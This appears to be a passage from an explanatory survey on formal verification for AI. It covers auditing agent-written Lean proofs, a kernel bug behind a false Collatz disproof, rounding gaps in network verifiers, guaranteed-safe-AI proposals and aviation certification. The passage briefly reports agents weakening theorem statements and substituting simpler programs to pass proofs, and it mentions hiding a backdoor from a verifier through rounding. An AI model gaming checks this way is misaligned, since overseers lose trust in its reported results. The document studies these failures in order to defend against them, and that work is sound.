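An agent that can edit a theorem's statement can make the theorem easier to prove. The auditor should therefore write or store the statement separately and use a tool to compare it with the submitted one. Lean's tool for this, comparator, takes a trusted "challenge" file containing the statement and a "solution" file containing the proof. It builds the solution in a sandbox, because Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, and checks the exported proof outside the sandbox. The sample settings in Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only the three standard axioms. They also leave the independent checker off, so an auditor who copies them has to turn it on.

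Some checking services offer less protection. The documentation of Axiom's *verify proof* warns that a creative adversary can make an invalid proof appear valid, and recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code.

Lwin's system applies these rules before it accepts an agent's proof:

- The proof may not contain unfinished steps, new axioms or compiled calculations.
- The statement must match a frozen copy, apart from spacing and comments, and no new definition may change what its names mean.
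- Under the strict policy, the theorem may depend only on the three standard axioms.
- A second agent, which can't see the first one's working, recompiles the proof and looks for weakened statements, circular definitions and assumptions that make the theorem empty.
- The checker's result, the reviewer's approval and the stored file must all carry the same *digest*, a short code computed from a file's contents.

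On 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, six combinations of model and software each solved every task under the benchmark's own rules. Under the strict axiom policy, the best solved 96 and the others 88 or 89. The agents weren't necessarily at fault, since some lemmas in the benchmark's repositories are unfinished or rely on compiled calculations, and any proof that uses them inherits the extra axioms.

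Review by a second agent is less certain than the automatic rules because the reviewer is also a language model, but it is affordable. On 672 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, review accounted for $1.20 of the average $4.72 cost per problem. The reviewer approved 662 proofs in the first round and the other ten in the second.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) freezes both the program and the theorem before the prover starts, so the prover can't substitute a simpler program, as some agents in Vero did. Two benchmarks came without programs, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write them and checked each one by hand against its specification. An agent may still prove a flawed specification like those in CLEVER, because freezing a statement doesn't correct it.

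### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves an even number and replaces an odd number N with 3N + 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It had no unfinished steps. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

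The proof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as excerpted by skybrian, Lean's developers explain that the kernel failed to check one argument in certain definitions of recursive data types. The flaw was in the program, and Lean's underlying logic was sound. nanoda did check that argument, but the old version had an unrelated gap, and the proof exploited both flaws. nanoda's developers had fixed their gap a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

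Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it on 28 July. Within an hour, Lean's developers proposed a fix that makes the kernel check the missing argument, and they released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also worked against comparator, and urges people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda too.

A proof is unlikely to trigger this bug by accident. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source files catches the faulty argument, so triggering the bug requires bypassing that part and sending the definition straight to the kernel. The bug therefore gives little reason to doubt older proofs written by people, but it is a serious matter for anyone who accepts proofs from an AI agent.

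In 2026, people working with AI tools also found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Patrick Hulin found another in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it six days before the Collatz bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs fixed by August, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of the five affected comparator.

An audit report should record the version of every checker, so that someone can repeat the check after a checker is fixed. The Collatz bug is on the public list of software vulnerabilities (OffSeq, *CVE-2026-72711*, 2026), so a security scanner can flag copies of Lean that still contain it.

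### Small kernels, several kernels and public tests

A smaller kernel is one way to reduce the risk. Lean's kernel contains the rules for recursive data types, where the Collatz bug was. Isabelle builds such types out of simpler definitions, using code outside its kernel. If that code goes wrong, the construction fails, but the kernel still rejects any false theorem. This design would have prevented the Collatz bug, though it takes more work to build each type. It does not rule out other soundness bugs, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the false disproof, acknowledges that Isabelle has had some too.

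Another option is to verify the kernel itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct. The checker runs 20 to 50% slower than the official one. But its code for recursive data types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too.

Running several checkers helps most when they have different bugs. Even against the outdated nanoda, the false disproof needed two separate bugs. Results on Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, suggest that checkers often share mistakes. In late November 2026 the site listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen entries rejected all of the proofs, and nine accepted at least one. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, so agreement between checkers is weaker evidence than it would be if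 their errors were independent.

Public tests show which checkers still have known bugs, and developers can run them on new checkers before release. Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers on the site in February, so the choice has grown quickly. But rejecting all 97 invalid proofs in the tests does not prove that a checker has no bugs. A suite compiled before July could have missed the Collatz bug, just as Lean's own tests did.

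For a proof written by an AI agent, the best practical choice is to use both the current official kernel and a separately written checker that passes all the tests. The second check adds little time. On the site's standard measure, the official checker takes 34 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, while nanoda takes 16 minutes and the fastest entry takes about one.

### The installed file and a clean build

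The auditor compares file digests to check whether the proof concerns the installed code, since changing even one byte of a file changes its digest. If the proof is about an executable, the auditor can compare that executable directly with the installed file. If the proof is about source code, the auditor has to compile the source first, and the comparison works only if the compiler produces identical output each time. The same check should cover libraries and, for a neural network, the weights and any code that rescales the inputs.

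The auditor should then rerun the build from a fresh copy of the source, with the recorded tool versions and no saved results. Otherwise a success message may come from an earlier version of the proof. Since August 2026, Lean's build tool has packed identical build results into identical archives on every machine, so two people can check whether their results match by comparing a single digest.

Even a matching file contains code that the proof doesn't cover. *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. Both bugs found in it were outside the proofs. One let an attacker disable the program through a part that had no specification. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that all compiled Lean programs depend on.

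### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Proofs about neural networks usually treat every number as exact, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. A common 32-bit format keeps only 24 binary digits, so above 16,777,216 it can represent only every second whole number. This network has a single ReLU unit:

```
y = ReLU(x + 16777216) − 16777216
```

Suppose a program adds x to a large number, then subtracts the large number to get y. In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every x between 0 and 1, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. In the 32-bit format, adding x doesn't change the large number, so y is always 0.

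Ordinary networks have smaller rounding errors, but these can still matter when two labels have nearly equal scores. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a search for such cases. They found images that a trained network misclassified, even though a verifier had proved that the network would classify every image within the permitted distance correctly. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that someone could exploit rounding to hide a backdoor from a verifier.

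Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier and the network. A verifier can protect its own calculation by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The engineer can allow for rounding in the network by requiring a margin between the proven bound and the required limit. For the earlier network with two ReLU units, the verifier proved that y is at most 0.5, and the required limit was 0.6. The network's few operations introduce a total rounding error of less than a millionth, so the requirement also holds when the network runs on a computer. The engineer has to work out this error for the actual hardware, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

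Kaulen and colleagues report that in VNN-COMP 2025 a correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool gained on average from guessing only if it was right more than 93.75% of the time. When tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to supply a counterexample, and the organisers ran its input through onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks. They used onnxruntime's outputs instead of those the tools reported, because some reported outputs were missing or differed from onnxruntime's.

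This procedure catches false counterexamples reliably. It catches a false proof only if another tool finds a real counterexample, so a false proof would still earn points if all the tools shared the same error. An auditor also needs to know which settings produced a verdict, because some methods give only probabilistic guarantees, such as the one based on conformal prediction in NNV, a 2025 entrant.

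A *proof-producing verifier* records the reasons for its verdict so that a much simpler program can check them. For the network with two ReLU units, it would record the split at z = 0 and the slope of 0.5 that settled the second case. The verifier may have tried many other splits and slopes first, but the checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every z and recompute the bound in each. The checker can use exact fractions, so the engineer doesn't have to trust the verifier's rounding. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues added proof output to Marabou. For larger networks the proof can be very long, because it needs an entry for every case. The proof also assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic, so the engineer still needs the margin.

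### An assumption list for a small component

An audit produces a list of everything that must be true for the claim to hold. The list below is for an invented example in which a language model wrote the total function in Rust, Aeneas translated it into Lean, and engineers installed the function in a pump controller. The claim is that for up to 1,000 readings between −1000 and 1000, the function returns the sum of their absolute values without overflow.

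| Assumption | Evidence | Check again when |
|---|---|---|
| The controller needs this sum | A pump engineer read the definition and confirmed 12 examples | The controller uses the sum differently |
| Every reading is between −1000 and 1000 | The sensor's driver rejects other values; tested, not proved | The sensor or driver changes |
| The code for "no reading", −2,147,483,648, never arrives | A run-time check blocks it before the call | The calling code changes |
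| There are at most 1,000 readings | The buffer has 1,000 places | The buffer changes |
| The theorem is the intended one and uses only standard axioms | Comparator matched it with the trusted copy; the axiom list has three entries | The proof or specification changes |
| Lean's kernel and nanoda don't share a bug that affects this proof | Current versions of both accepted it, and both reject all 97 invalid test proofs | Anyone reports a bug in either |
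| The Lean version matches the Rust source | Both gave the same output on a million random inputs; not proved | The function or Aeneas changes |
| The compiler and processor preserve the program's meaning | Ordinary tests on the device; not proved | Either one changes |
| The installed file comes from the verified source | A clean rebuild gave the same digest | Every release |
| Nobody relies on the proof for running time or sensor accuracy | The claim excludes both, and the pump team has confirmed this in writing | The controller gets new requirements |

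## From a proven component to a claim about the whole system

The assumption list for the pump controller refers mostly to things outside the verified function, such as the sensor's driver and the size of the buffer. An engineer who wants to make a claim about the whole pump has to show that those other parts do what the proof assumes. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* is the standard way to do this. Each component gets a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. The simplest rule for combining two contracts is:

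```
If its surroundings provide P, component A guarantees Q.
Component B guarantees P.
Therefore A and B together guarantee Q.
```

The engineer *discharges* the assumption P by proving that B provides it. Two components can also rely on each other. Suppose A keeps its output at or below 10 as long as B's output was at most 10 one step earlier, and B has the same contract with the roles reversed. If both start at or below 10, induction shows that they stay there. The one-step delay is essential because if each contract referred to the other component's output at the same moment, both could output 1,000 without breaking either contract, since neither assumption would hold.

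### Two correct proofs and a collision

Take a car that travels at up to 20 metres per second and has two verified components:

- The controller brakes fully when a stationary obstacle is 45 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second, the car stops within 40 metres.
- The brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second if the road is dry.

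Both proofs are correct, but on a wet road the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, so it needs 67 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second. The two contracts together establish only that the car stops in time if the road is dry, and no part of the car ensures a dry road. The engineer could add a third component that limits the speed on wet roads to 16 metres per second, from which the car could stop within 43 metres. The controller would need a new proof for that case, and the new component would have to recognise a wet road.

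An unmet assumption of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose engineers had worked out that a value related to horizontal speed would always fit in a 16-bit integer on that rocket's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the value overflowed, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

Engineers can also start from the requirement on the whole system and work out what each component must do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that learned components often have no formal specification to prove, and recommend methods that infer a contract for each component from the system's requirement. In the car, the controller's proof shows that the camera software must report every obstacle by the time the obstacle is 45 metres away. Engineers can test whether the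 software does this, even though they cannot prove it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide guarantees of this kind about effects on the outside world. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- a *world model*, which is an environment model that predicts how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable;
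- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

They rank the ways of building each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
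| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | An automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. Where neither is available, the definition also allows an estimate that converges to such a bound as the computation continues. This is much weaker, because the estimate may still be wrong when somebody has to rely on it.

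The paper also allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one decision per second, even with a perfect proof, this bound falls to 92% after a day if ε is one in a million, and to 37% after 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, if ε is one in 1,000. The paper therefore recommends monitoring the world model while the system runs and switching to a trusted backup when the model's predictions fail, as the Simplex architecture does for a controller.

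Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They would extend proof-carrying code to hardware, so that a chip would run only programs that came with a proof of safety. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, proof requirements could stop them at several points, including the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones.

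Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument for "only" on Kurt Gödel's theorem that every statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They note that computers have finitely many states and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AGI may find. The conclusion is right for a fully described finite machine, but the proof may be far too long to find, so a system without a *known* proof may still be safe. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that the description leaves out.

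### Objections to modelling the world

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating all of the software risk would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

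Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list a range of possible actions and the verifier cover them all. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. This answers the charge that the method ignores uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough to use. If the model assumes that people might do almost anything, the verifier may be unable to approve any action.

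An older objection is that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel giving this warning. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits.

Even with the right equations, engineers would still have to do the computation. Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot produce anything harmful. Such a proof would require predicting the effects of a new virus, which would mean simulating years of a human body's life. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need detailed starting data. Dickson notes that a map of one-millionth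 of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take a million times as much.

According to a reply posted with the essay, Dickson attacks a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. They claimed only that a synthesiser could provably refuse to make *certain* pathogens. A machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the body, and engineers could verify it with the methods used for ordinary code. But their paper also proposes an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to that proposal, since a new pathogen would not be on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest inferring the starting data from observations, with cautious allowances for what remains unknown.

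They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need one. But a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might follow, which requires a much more complete model than an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan that works.

### Objections about harm, size and the installed machine

Even a perfect world model would not settle what counts as harm. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a rule against false content would not prevent misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and a measurable substitute for harm may stop corresponding to actual harm once an AI system optimises for the substitute.

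Dalrymple and colleagues mostly reply by making the task of specification smaller. Engineers can begin with requirements that are easy to state, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or an AI chip that stops working after a set time. They can specify the safety of a whole car without specifying its object detector. AI systems can also propose specifications and find cases where two specifications conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal too. Yet someone testing a chatbot can notice a kind of harm that nobody had defined, while a verifier checks only the properties that have been formally specified.

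Current models are also far too large for network verifiers, which struggle with transformers a hundred-thousandth the size of a modest language model. Tegmark and Omohundro agree that the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues would apply generate-and-check to plans and designs, verifying each output instead of the network that produced it. They argue that a world model may be much simpler than the AI system, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well. The verifier has to check outputs as fast as the system needs them, which is easier for a bridge design than for a car's steering.

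Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with ordinary code. They argue that a network's advantage lies in learning, so once it has found a good algorithm, verified code could run that algorithm just as efficiently. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers, and researchers proved the code correct in Dafny. Researchers still find it hard to fully explain networks with a few hundred parameters, so nobody has shown that the method would work for a language model.

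The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but says that building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for later systems. Tegmark and Omohundro consider even very large costs worth paying to avoid human extinction. That is a reason for governments to require proofs, but it doesn't make a company that supplies them more competitive.

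Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do much of the work. Dickson accepted that AI would help prove theorems but doubted that it would transform modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived. Specifications took up most of the human effort in the Signal proofs, which supports his view that AI would help more with proofs than with specifications. The Signal proofs also show that proving properties of software can take little human effort even without superintelligence.

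Dickson's last objection is that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. A buyer can't easily confirm that every wire in a synthesiser matches the design, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, so that an altered machine fails authentication. That would protect a machine after it is built, but someone would still have to confirm that the manufacturer built it correctly.

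### Where the programmes stand

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme based on these ideas since mid-2024. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It originally aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

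ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled a second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical equipment.

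Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

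There is good evidence that verified software resists attack. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood prolonged attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. ARIA attributes its new direction to the pace of AI progress and does not cite Dickson's objections, but the change moves the programme to the area where those objections are weakest, because a program's surroundings are mostly other programs. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems later. She also lists Dickson's last objection as an open problem, since anyone who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

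Other people who worked on the two proposals have started smaller efforts. Tegmark co-authored the vericoding benchmark described earlier. Yoshua Bengio, who worked with Dalrymple on the 2024 paper, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build an AI system that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. These estimates could help filter out harmful actions, but they would not prove that an action is safe.

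### Joining different kinds of evidence in a safety case

Few real systems have a proof for every part. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each of them. The evidence can be a proof, a statistical limit, a test report or an expert's judgement.

For the car with the speed limiter, the main claim could be a limit on how often it fails to stop for a stationary obstacle:

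| Smaller claim | Evidence | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The controller stops the car if the other parts work | Proof | 0 |
| The camera software reports the obstacle in time | 29,956 independent trials without a miss | 1 in 10,000 |
| The brakes slow the car as specified | 2,995 independent stops without a failure | 1 in 1,000 |
| The limiter recognises a wet road | 299 independent wet roads, all recognised | 1 in 100 |

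The car can fail to stop only if at least one part fails, so its failure rate is at most the sum of the four limits, or 1.11%. This holds even if the failures are related. Each of the three statistical limits has 95% confidence, so there is up to a 15% chance that at least one is wrong, and the sum has only 85% confidence. To reach 95% for the whole claim, engineers would need about 37% more trials of each part.

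The limiter accounts for 90% of the total. Testing the camera software ten times as much would lower the total from 1.11% to 1.10%, while testing the limiter ten times as much would lower it to 0.21%. The proof removes one source of failure, but it cannot make the whole claim stronger than the evidence for the limiter. The zero assigned to the proven component also depends on the trusted base, which has no measured failure rate.

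Redundant parts can improve on this, because the system fails only if all of them fail. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation, in which two independent detectors that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 both miss the same one only once in a million. But independence is hard to establish. If fog blinds both detectors in 1 encounter in 10,000, the combined rate is at least 100 times the calculated rate.

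A safety case can also fail because its authors set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Reviewers therefore look for hazards the argument leaves out, as well as checking the evidence for those it includes.

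### What aviation authorities accept

Aircraft makers need an authority's approval before installing safety-critical software. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers of conventional software must connect every function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. They must also show what happens when equipment fails or a sensor supplies bad data. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests.

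A neural network doesn't fit these rules well, because nobody can connect an individual weight to a requirement. High accuracy isn't enough, because regulators also examine the training data and the methods used to validate the model, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Developers have to establish the model's limits, identify when its confidence falls, and show that those limits don't create unacceptable risks. A proof that a network meets an input-output bound can support part of that case, but it doesn't show whether the training data covered rare weather.

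The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning these expectations into rules, but they were not final in September 2026:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | EASA still had to respond to the comments on 10 September 2026 |
| A second proposal | Requirements for particular areas of aviation | To follow the first |
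| AI Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Guidance on how to meet EASA's expectations | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

EASA says the first proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and should keep aviation at its current level of safety. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports the move towards area-specific requirements. EASA (2026) describes its approach as risk-based and covering a system's whole life. Earlier issues of the concept paper introduced *learning assurance*, which means evidence that developers controlled errors in the data and the training, and that the model works on inputs that were not in its training data.

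The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also developing guidance, and its 2024 roadmap distinguishes models whose weights stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn in service. Fixed models are much easier to certify because the evidence still describes the installed system. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group in 2019 to write a process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

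In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint study of formal methods as evidence for learning assurance. The study used a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part, the same kind of network that Collins contributed to the verification competition. The proofs covered properties such as stability under small input changes, but the developers still needed data and tests to show that the estimates were accurate.

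Authorities can also approve an individual system before general rules exist by setting special conditions for it. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA was updating such conditions for large aeroplanes. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that in early 2026 the agency might certify an AI system that detects other air traffic, and that it would continue to assess the system's safety in service.
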